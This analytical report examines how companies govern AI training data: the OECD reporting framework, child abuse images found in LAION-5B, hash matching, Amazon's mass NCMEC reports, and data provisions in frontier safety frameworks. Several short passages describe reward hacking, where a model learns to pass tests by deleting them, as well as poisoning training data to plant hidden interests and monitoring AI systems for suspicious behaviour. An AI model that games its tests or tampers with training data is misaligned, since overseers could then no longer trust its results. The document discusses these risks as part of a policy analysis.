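Companies can complete the questionnaire in a few hours, which is far less work than an outside audit of trillions of tokens, so more of them are likely to agree to it. Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation, also argues that the framework makes it easier to compare how companies reduce risk. The group favours consistent expectations across countries because they help companies that operate in several of them.

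Participants told the OECD that writing a report helped their technical, legal and executive teams communicate and clarify who was responsible for what. A lawyer who has to explain how the company protects copyright may find that nobody has recorded where a dataset came from. A company can get this benefit without outside verification if it wants to find such gaps.

Public statements also give others something to check later. Amazon's promise not to train on Bedrock prompts is specific enough that it could support a deception case in the United States if it proved false, but its reference to a "comprehensive approach" to data quality is probably too vague to do so.

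The system's weakness is that careful and careless companies can submit nearly identical answers. Making the reports easier to compare worsens this problem if readers take similar reports as a sign of similar conduct. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether anyone independent has audited parts of their reports, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then see which claims rested only on the company's word, without the OECD having to inspect datasets itself. Bogen and colleagues also suggest adding quantitative measures and setting minimum expectations for answers, but warn that demanding too much detail could drive away smaller companies.

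Many participants strongly oppose ranking the reports. They argue that companies could be penalized for honesty, which is a reasonable concern, since a company that admits its filters miss 5% of private records may look worse than one that reports no figure. But the framework is partly meant to let people compare companies, and the reports are public. Outsiders can score them whether or not participants approve, as the Cambridge reviewers did with the replies to the UK government. A fairer scoring system would give companies credit for disclosing an error rate, even a high one.

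### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026. It combines multiple-choice questions with written answers and has separate tracks for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI systems. It keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions. According to the OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries tested it before the launch.

Multiple-choice answers should be easier to count. The next analysis would improve on the general descriptions from 2025 if it reported how many model developers filter their pre-training data, although the OECD still would not know whether the developers' answers were true.

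The separate tracks are useful because many companies that use AI have never trained a model. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller companies often couldn't answer questions about data quality because their suppliers held the relevant information. A Canadian government toolkit for small companies that use AI, which the Japanese guide summarises, lists assessing risks, monitoring systems after release and adopting technical standards as the parts of the code these companies find hardest to apply. The data provision is not on the list, probably because these companies leave training to others.

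Version 2.0 could therefore attract many more reports without revealing much more about training data. By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to use it, including the operator of the Paris metro. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Cohere were on the OECD's list, but Anthropic and Google, which took part in the first round, were not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so both companies could still submit one, but only reports received by 1 September 2026 will count towards its next review.

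## Pledges to keep sexual abuse images out of training data

The G7 left child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of its code, and the UK government listed it only as one of several kinds of harmful content. Companies have made firmer promises about it elsewhere. Most of these promises came after researchers reported in December 2023 that they had found CSAM in a public dataset used to train some of the most popular image generators.

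### The images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, paired with captions. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION points out that it never distributed the images; developers download them from the links. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used series of image generators, trained it on parts of the dataset.

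For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B mainly by comparing its images with databases of known abuse material. He was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online platforms. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

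The true number is probably much higher. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined about 32 million entries, well under 1% of the dataset, and called their count "a significant undercount". The confirmed images amount to about one in 32,000 of the entries examined, but that rate holds for the rest of the dataset only if those entries were typical of it.

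According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, Stanford researchers reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) without looking at the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. The images came from many kinds of website, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so a developer could not have avoided them just by excluding obscure sites.

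LAION had filtered its links for illegal content before releasing them, but it had some warning that the filters had failed. Developers had been pointing out at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). LAION took its datasets offline after the Stanford report.

This did not remove the copies that developers had already made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them. Google had already decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator built on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

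LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had worked with Stanford, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images. They removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, according to 404 Media. LAION describes the dataset as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM", so unknown links could remain.

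Thiel praised the new version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still in circulation. Cleaning the dataset did not change those models, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion popular for making explicit pictures, stayed easily accessible until the company Runway ML removed it that same week.

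### How hash matching works

Thiel's main method, hash matching, is also the usual way for a developer to check its own data. It lets a company search for abuse images without keeping a collection of them to compare against.

1. An analyst confirms that an image is CSAM. At NCMEC, analysts review each image or video at least three times.
2. Software converts the file into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint.
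3. The organisation adds the hash to a list and shares the list with companies. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts its list at more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, shared with 78 companies that had chosen to use it.
4. The developer runs the same software on every image in its dataset and compares the results with the list.
5. The developer removes the matches and reports them, preferably after a person has checked that they are real.

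There are two main types of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so false matches are extremely rare, but it misses resized copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar pictures similar hashes, and the developer must decide how similar two hashes have to be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

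Both types can find only images that somebody has already confirmed and listed, so they miss new photographs of abuse and newly generated fakes. A perceptual hash can also miss a known image that has changed so much that its fingerprint falls outside the threshold.

Thiel tried to get around this with two other techniques. One searched for the nearest neighbours of known images, meaning pictures that a computer represents in a similar way. The other used classifiers to estimate whether an image was abusive. Together these found many new candidates that outside organisations then verified. But a classifier's estimate is weaker evidence than a match with a listed image, and someone with legal authority to view the picture has to settle doubtful cases. A developer's promise to scan for "known CSAM" is therefore achievable, but it is much weaker than a promise of a clean dataset.

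### The Safety by Design principles

On 23 April 2024, four months after the Stanford report, ten companies signed the Safety by Design principles. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting child abuse material, drew them up with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July (Invoke, 2024).

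The principles cover the development, deployment and maintenance of generative AI. For the development stage, the companies promise to keep CSAM out of their training data, according to The Independent's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI*. A developer that trains a model on billions of web images could not guarantee that none of them are CSAM.

Amazon (2026) has committed to "responsibly source and safeguard" its training datasets. It says it does this by scanning public web data for known CSAM before training, then removing and reporting what it finds. This is a stronger commitment than the G7's "appropriate" safeguards because it specifies what to look for, when to look and what to do with any matches. It doesn't specify how much of the illegal material the scan must catch.

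An image generator could still produce abuse images even if every illegal image were removed from its training data, because it can combine things that it learned separately. This is how it can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. Before the LAION findings, researchers thought that models produced abuse images by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children, according to The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, an earlier joint study with Thorn, found that people were using the models and techniques behind realistic adult content to produce CSAM.

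This is the argument for keeping depictions of children apart from adult sexual content in training data. A company making a general image generator might exclude pornography, since its customers are more likely to want pictures of families. One making an adult-content generator might exclude children instead. Hash lists of CSAM don't help with either exclusion, because the excluded material is legal. The developer needs classifiers that recognise nudity and estimate age, and these will sometimes mistake a young-looking adult for a child or the reverse. As with other filtering, anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it on the material the developer left out.

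### The White House commitments of September 2024

The White House arranged another set of promises on 12 September 2024, this time covering image-based sexual abuse of adults as well as children. Such abuse includes sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent and making fake ones with AI.

Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse (White House, 2024). All except Common Crawl also promised to test their models for this kind of misuse during development, and to remove nude images from training datasets "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" (Fortune, 2024).

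Some qualification is reasonable, because a model that helps doctors examine skin conditions needs pictures of bare skin, and a model that only produces text cannot generate a fake nude photograph. But, as under the G7 code, each company decides what is appropriate, so a company could remove every nude image or none and say it had kept its promise.

The promise to source data responsibly has no such qualification, but "irresponsible" sourcing is hard to define. For adult images, the difficulty is partly technical, because a picture that someone posted willingly can look exactly like one that a former partner posted out of revenge, and no filter can detect consent from the pixels. Removing all nudity avoids the need to determine consent, so the qualified promise may be more useful.

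Common Crawl's participation matters because many developers start from its archive, as LAION did. ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* calls it a key source for training both chatbots and image generators. If Common Crawl removed a harmful page, every later dataset built from the new archive would benefit. Google, Meta, Amazon and Stability AI had all signed the Thorn principles but are not listed among the companies making either promise about data.

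### Amazon's million reports

US law does not require a company to look for CSAM in its training data. Staca Shehan, a vice president at NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that online platforms must report apparent child sexual exploitation to its CyberTipline when they have actual knowledge of it (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). They do not have to search for it or supply consistent, detailed information. The voluntary pledges are therefore important because they add a promise to look. Without that promise, a company can avoid having anything to report by never scanning.

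On 29 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of pieces of what it believed to be abuse material in its AI training data during 2025. According to the version republished by The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon accounted for the vast majority of the more than one million AI-related reports to NCMEC in 2025.

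NCMEC's fuller figures, in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, put the total at 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. They break down roughly as follows:

| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, without text prompts | Over 145,000 |
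| Users uploading a file with text prompts to try to generate CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unclear way | Over 133,000 |

Only the first two rows concern training data. The second row's figure, 12,000, is larger than Bloomberg's article suggested. An NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that other companies made just "a handful" of such reports. The official may have meant a small share, since 12,000 is about 1% of Amazon's total.

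For months, people misread Amazon's reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that such images were flooding the internet, citing 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of them, and by its account none involved AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the confusion partly to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. A company could tick it because a user had generated an abusive image or because a scan had found an old photograph in a training dataset.

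Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. In April 2026, it wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, that a human review had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 detections as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

That is about 250 false alarms for every real image. Amazon says it scanned billions of pieces of content. If it scanned two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800, but only about one in 457,000 was a confirmed abuse image, so even a low error rate produced far more false alarms than real finds. Amazon could reasonably accept this when deciding what to delete, since losing a million harmless pictures out of billions would hardly affect a model. Sending every match to an organisation that helps police find abused children was much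 less reasonable.

### Where the images came from

Even the genuine reports were of little use to NCMEC. Its CyberTipline director, Fallon McNulty, told Bloomberg that Amazon had supplied almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC therefore could not trace the images or ask websites to remove them, and it told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". It also told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its hash value, so NCMEC could not detect the false positives itself.

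Amazon disclosed little about its sources. It said the data came from outside the company, including the public web, and that about 99.97% of the reports resulted from scanning "non-proprietary" training data. It also said it lacked the details investigators needed because of how it had obtained the data. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

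The information was missing at least partly by design. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* reports that an Amazon representative told NCMEC the company had intentionally designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or associated users. But by April, Amazon could identify web addresses for confirmed images "where available" and give them to NCMEC. A developer that discards the address of each image can still clean its own dataset, but it can't help anyone remove the original from the web. Recording where each image came from costs little compared with training a model and could help police find a child.

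### Reading a high count

A company may report a lot of child sexual abuse material in its training data because the data contains a lot of it, because the company checks thoroughly, or both. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images are evidence of both, since they were in the material it had collected and its scan caught them before training. The million false positives mostly resulted from the threshold Amazon chose for the scan. Neither figure measures how many abuse images the scan missed.

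A low count is just as ambiguous. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and have reported potential CSAM. Meta said it also scans, but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and has not reported any from its training data. It might have used cleaner sources or fewer images, or its scan might have missed some CSAM. To compare the companies fairly, a reader would need to know how many images each one scanned, which hash lists and thresholds it used, and how many matches a person confirmed. Amazon has published more of this information than the others, though only after its reports had embarrassed the company.

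If the public treats the largest number of reports as the worst result, companies will have a reason to scan less. Pfefferkorn defended Amazon on similar grounds, arguing that people had taken its reports as a sign that its products were unusually prone to generating abuse images, when the company was trying to keep such images out of its models. She also harshly criticised Amazon for sending NCMEC so many useless reports.

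### Progress reports and outside checks

Signatories of the Thorn principles are supposed to report their progress publicly. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promises annual transparency reports from 2025, and Thorn (2025) published a page of progress reports that March. There are now eleven named signatories, including Invoke. Amazon's account of its 2025 work gives the number of detections, the number confirmed and the false positive rate, which is more than any company gave the UK government in 2023 or than Amazon gave the OECD.

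This account still comes from Amazon itself, which decided which matches were false and has not published the underlying review. Amazon also says that it is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM, but that depends on how hard it has looked. No independent audit of a signatory's training data under the principles appears to be public. Thorn would have a potential conflict of interest in conducting one because it sells detection tools to AI companies and receives cloud-computing credits from Amazon, although Amazon did not use Thorn's tools to scan this training data.

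NCMEC also has financial ties to Amazon, which is one of its funders and has a seat on its board, but it has still criticised Amazon by name. In its report covering 2025, NCMEC listed the companies whose reports most often lacked the information needed to work out where an offence had happened. Amazon and Invoke, both signatories of the Thorn principles, were on the list. None of Invoke's 2,838 reports contained usable location information, though NCMEC did not specify how many, if any, concerned training data.

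Grassley added to the pressure in April 2026 by opening a Senate inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies. By August, Amazon had people reviewing matches from the public web before it reported them, and its reports included web addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The committee credits Grassley for these changes, but NCMEC had noticed significant improvements at Amazon in early 2026, so NCMEC's complaints and the Bloomberg article may deserve some of the credit.

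This scrutiny improved the reports that Amazon sends to NCMEC, but nobody involved inspected Amazon's training data. Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it, whereas an outsider would need Amazon's permission to run the same search on its dataset.

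## What developers' own frameworks say about training data

Amazon scans for abuse images under its child safety commitments. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework, written to meet its promise at the Seoul summit, separately covers risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. One sentence of the framework is about reviewing training data for unsafe material. It is short and vague, but it is the most direct statement on the subject among the deployment safeguards that METR quotes from twelve companies' frameworks.

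METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed this type of framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and identifies nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, ways of holding themselves accountable, and plans for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine explain when they would hold back a release, and nine say when they will test their models. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing for a model's full abilities, so that a weak test doesn't make the model look safer than it is.

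Training data is not one of the nine common elements METR lists. METR was looking for what the frameworks share, so a rule that appears in only one or two of them would not get its own heading. It quotes Amazon's sentence about training data under deployment safeguards, next to filters on users' prompts, as Amazon's framework does. The comparison is good evidence that controlling training data is not a standard part of a safety framework, but it doesn't show how many companies do it. For example, Google DeepMind described an approval process for datasets to the UK government in 2023, but the safeguards METR quotes from its framework do not include it. Amazon and Anthropic both describe their frameworks as one part of a larger safety effort.

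### The provisions side by side

The table gives the provision in each framework that comes closest to a rule about training data. The Anthropic and OpenAI entries come from their 2026 documents, and the others from the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. A "duty" is something the company commits to doing or achieving, a "current practice" is something it reports doing, and an "example" is one option among several.

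| Developer | Framework | Closest provision | Stage of training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Review data to "identify and redact" material that could cause unsafe behaviour | "Various" stages | Current practice, listed as an example |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Search development records for training data at odds with its published principles | Not specified | Plan |
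| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Restrict customers' fine-tuning without safeguards | Fine-tuning by customers | Duty |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Protect training data from unauthorised access | Not specified | Current practice |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Safety post-training | Post-training | Example |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Train models to refuse harmful requests | Not specified | Example |
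| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Techniques that make a model refuse harmful requests | Not specified | Current practice, listed as an example |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Train models to be honest and controllable | Not specified | Current practice |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Reduce risk to a moderate level by unspecified means | Not specified | Duty to reach a result |
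| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them | After training | Duty to reach a result |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Safeguards that have proved effective before release | Not specified | Duty to reach a result |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Classifiers, blocklists and human review of outputs | After training | Current practice |

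Only the first three rows concern what data a model may learn from. Google DeepMind, Magic and xAI mention training that shapes behaviour, which requires data, but they commit only to the behaviour and set no standard for the data.

xAI also has a data provision of an unusual kind, because the training data it worries about would belong to somebody else. Developers can train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. xAI tries to stop outsiders from collecting its models' reasoning on a large scale, because a competitor could use it to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. The risk is real whatever xAI's commercial motive, since a copy made this way would not come with xAI's safeguards. Anthropic once had a similar commitment for its less capable models but dropped it in October 2024, reasoning that those models had not reached potentially harmful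 thresholds.

### Amazon's sentence

Amazon says it uses a "rigorous data review process" at various stages of training to find and redact data that could lead to "unsafe behaviors". It does not specify whether it redacts only the dangerous paragraph or discards the whole document. Redacting only the paragraph would preserve more useful text.

Amazon's framework doesn't make clear which harms its training-data review is meant to prevent. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and AI that fully automates AI research, so the review might target passages about pathogens or malware. But "unsafe behaviors" could equally mean rudeness, bias or a readiness to obey harmful requests, and a virology paper gives a model knowledge without making it behave badly. A review that removed hateful posts and kept every virology paper would still fit Amazon's description.

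Amazon's statement covers "various" stages of training, which is better than a promise limited to pre-training but may not include all of them. Amazon also describes data it adds rather than removes, saying that domain experts help it obtain the data for supervised fine-tuning and human feedback.

The sentence's main weakness is that it isn't binding. Amazon presents the review as one of several "examples of current safety mitigations", along with training for safe behaviour, filters on prompts and responses, resistance to malicious fine-tuning, and procedures for incidents. Amazon promises only to apply appropriate safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, so it could replace the data review with something else and still keep that promise.

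Amazon also says it will implement its safeguards, including this review, "upon determining" that a model has reached a critical threshold. By then the model has already learned from its pre-training data, so reviewing that data could help only a later model. Amazon presumably reviews data routinely, without waiting for a dangerous test result, but the framework does not require it to.

Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, but it makes no such promise about its data reviews. Readers therefore may not learn how much text Amazon redacted or how much hazardous material the review missed. Amazon will also test models again after applying its safeguards. A good result would be reassuring, but it would not show whether the data review had contributed, since the filters on prompts might be entirely responsible.

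Finally, Amazon faces no specific consequence for skipping the data review. It will not deploy a model that crosses a threshold if it cannot adequately reduce the risk. Senior leaders, including the chief security officer, receive the test results and decide whether to deploy the model, and nobody outside the company has a role in the decision. A deception case over the promise of a "rigorous" review would be difficult unless Amazon did no review at all, because the word is so vague.

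Amazon's promise to scan for known CSAM is much easier to check. An equally specific promise about weapons information would be harder to make, because no organisation keeps an agreed list of hazardous passages to match against.

### Limits on customers' training data

The chipmaker Nvidia addresses the data that its customers use to fine-tune models. In its framework, it promises measures to restrict customers from freely fine-tuning frontier models with its NeMo Customizer tool unless safeguards are in place. These measures are meant to make it harder to retrain a model on data about dangerous tasks or to weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

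Nvidia's wording is firmer than Amazon's because Nvidia promises that the measures "will" be in place, and it also identifies a particular way of causing harm. Nvidia does not explain what counts as a safeguard. It might scan the dataset a customer uploads, check who the customer is, or test the model afterwards. Only scanning the dataset would be a data audit of the kind the UK government recommended in 2023.

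The restriction also applies only to people who use Nvidia's tool, so someone with a copy of the weights could fine-tune the model with other software. As METR points out, safeguards on deployment work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Amazon tries to solve this problem by training its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, which, if it worked, would protect any copy of the weights. However, Amazon's framework does not specify how much fine-tuning the models can withstand, and a determined attacker can keep training.

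Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has a framework that addresses different harms. According to METR, it covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as illegal discrimination and insecure code. Training data matters a great deal to the last two, since a model that has learned from flawed programs will tend to write flawed programs. However, the safeguards METR quotes, which include blocklists, classifiers and human review of outputs, belong to the stage Cohere calls deployment and maintenance. They could catch an insecure program after the model has written it, but they would not make the model better at programming.

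### The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not require the company to filter hazardous material out of training data. Anthropic has tested such filtering by scoring pre-training documents for harmfulness and removing those above a chosen threshold.

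The closest thing to a data rule in the policy is a plan to look for training data that conflicts with Anthropic's constitution, a published document that describes the character and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical work on developing models and to use AI to search them for problems that include such data, security threats, and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It calls this having "eyes on everything" and lists it among its plans for AI that could automate the work of its own researchers.

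This plan responds to the worry that someone, possibly an AI system, could tamper with the next model's training. For example, an employee might secretly add examples that teach Claude to favour the employee's interests. A filter for weapons information would not catch these examples, but a complete log might help expose them because it would record who added them and when. Someone or something would still have to notice that they are suspicious.

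Anthropic also recommends that all developers of such powerful AI make a strong argument that nobody has trained their models with dangerous goals, whether on purpose or by accident. It names access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and tests of model behavior as evidence. It does not list examining the training data, though that seems an obvious way to support the argument. Anthropic also says that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

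The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. If a report describes a protection, Anthropic must either maintain it or report any noteworthy change. A data review described in a Risk Report would therefore be harder to abandon quietly than the one in Amazon's list of examples. Anthropic may redact details of its training methods from the public version, but it must disclose that it has done so.

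Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and an outside organisation reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not judge the results, so Anthropic could pass it after checking only a small, unrepresentative sample of data, as long as it reported this honestly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI (2026) says it remains the foundation of its approach. On 28 May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The newer framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but it has no rule about what may go into a training dataset.

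Training data appears there only as an asset to protect, along with model weights and customers' data. OpenAI commits to protecting the integrity of these assets as well as their secrecy. This could help against data poisoning by an intruder who alters a stored dataset. It doesn't help against malicious web pages that OpenAI collects itself, because those are poisoned before OpenAI collects them.

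OpenAI also mentions post-training, but as a reason to reassess a model. If further post-training materially changes what a model can do, the company may have to update the report on the model's risks. The report need not describe the examples or rewards that produced the change.

### Why the frameworks start from capabilities

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The company describes how an AI model could contribute to a disaster, then sets a capability threshold at which this becomes plausible. It tests whether its models reach the threshold. If one does, the company adds safeguards and checks that they work. If they don't, it delays the release or stops development.

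A model crosses Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons, for example, if it gives a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what the person could get from published research or other tools. The threshold applies regardless of how the model gained this ability, whether it memorised a protocol from a single paper or pieced one together from ordinary textbooks.

Anthropic's history explains why companies prefer not to specify how they will meet their safety goals. Its first policy, from 2023, required a set of protections for each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put these protections in place in time. In October 2024 the company replaced detailed safeguards with general standards so that it could adapt as it learned more about the risks.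 By 2026 it had concluded that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and it now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make about safety.

This makes sense when the technology changes every few months. A company that had promised in 2023 to use a particular classifier might now be committed to a poor one. Google DeepMind's approach is similar to Anthropic's. Before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate.

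Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility: developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Flexibility also serves companies' self-interest, because a rule about results lets them avoid discussing their training data, which is among their most closely guarded secrets.

### Whether outcome rules make data rules unnecessary

Defenders of these frameworks could argue that a rule about results is better than a rule about data. Suppose one company removes ten thousand papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data, but its model works out the missing steps and helps a user make a weapon anyway. Another company keeps the papers and reliably blocks every dangerous answer. A rule about results would favour the second company, whose model is safer, while a rule about data would favour the first.

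Outcome rules can also preserve more of a model's usefulness. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that block answers about biological and chemical weapons. A vaccine researcher with an exemption could get help that other users could not. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data would withhold it from the researcher too.

The main problem with this argument is that a developer has to choose the pre-training data before there is a model to test, and filtering the data afterwards means repeating pre-training. The frameworks allow any safeguard in theory, but once a model crosses a threshold, the practical options are mostly safeguards that can be applied to a finished model.

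OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a good example of a developer assessing a model against a capability threshold after pre-training. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. The threshold was useful because a critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release, but it could not affect the data already used to pre-train Astra.

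Developers could reply that they don't have to wait for the final test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers models that the company forecasts will reach the critical level, and Amazon tests its models during training. A company that expects its next model to be dangerous has good reason to filter the data in advance, because it will otherwise face an expensive problem later. The outcome rule therefore gives the company an incentive to filter but doesn't specify how.

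I expect this incentive to be fairly weak, because adding classifiers and refusal training at the end usually costs a developer much less than a new pre-training run.

Tests during training also happen after the model has trained on much of the data, and a partly trained model may not yet show what it will eventually be able to do. Neither company's framework requires a decision about data when a forecast is worrying.

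There are other reasons not to rely entirely on outcomes. Tests can miss things, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since more ability may emerge in real use. Safeguards that depend on a test result will arrive late if the test understates the danger. A data filter does not depend on the test result. It also stays effective if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the developer's classifiers, at least until the thief fine-tunes the missing knowledge back in.

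Capability tests also cannot detect harms that happen when a company collects data, such as storing an abuse image or copying a pirated novel. Safety frameworks mostly address catastrophes, so they can reasonably leave these harms to other rules. But because the tests miss them, outcome rules can replace data rules only for dangerous abilities, and only in part.

The argument for outcome rules shows, at most, that developers shouldn't all be forced to remove the same material. Each developer still has to decide what to remove before pre-training. A framework could require it to record, before training starts, which abilities it expects the model to have, which hazardous material it will remove, and why it is keeping the rest. The UK government's 2023 guidance came close to this when it advised companies to use data audits in their risk assessments before development. The developer would still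 choose what to remove, and reviewers could later compare its reasons with the test results.

The value of such a rule would depend on how accurately developers can forecast dangerous abilities and how well filtering prevents them. If filtering barely worked, recording the decision would accomplish little.

### Anthropic's check on post-training data

Anthropic set itself a goal for checking data from a later stage of training. Its policy requires it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company describes them as goals it will openly grade its progress against, not as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of goals it has since completed, changed or dropped.

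In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having a "systematic oversight process over our training data" by 1 October. Anthropic planned to examine a representative sample of the post-training data and rewards used to train its main Claude models, look for egregious conflicts with the constitution, and describe the process in its Risk Reports. It was moderately confident it would succeed, and planned to extend the check later to other models in high-stakes use.

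Including rewards was sensible, because in reinforcement learning a model can learn something from the scoring rule that appears in no document. For example, if a model is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, and it can pass by deleting the tests, it may learn to cheat. Somebody who read only the tasks in the dataset would miss the problem, because every task looks harmless.

The goal was also more specific than Amazon's sentence. It stated the stage of training, the standard for judging the data and where Anthropic would report on the process, but not the sample size or an acceptable error rate. It also covered only conflicts that Claude itself could detect. This makes it practical to check a lot of data, but an earlier version of Claude with a subtle flaw in its values might not detect the same flaw in the data for the next version.

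Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It had stopped running the process routinely after early runs found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching. A recent repeat on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. The company said it was reconsidering which goals were most effective for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

This is a respectable reason to stop, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it rather than quietly dropping the goal. But finding nothing could mean either that the data was clean or that the check was bad at finding problems, and the retirement notice gives no detection rate. Anthropic could distinguish these by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the process caught. The same goal included plans to test Anthropic's assessments of Claude's behaviour on deliberately misaligned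 models, but it included no equivalent test for the data check.

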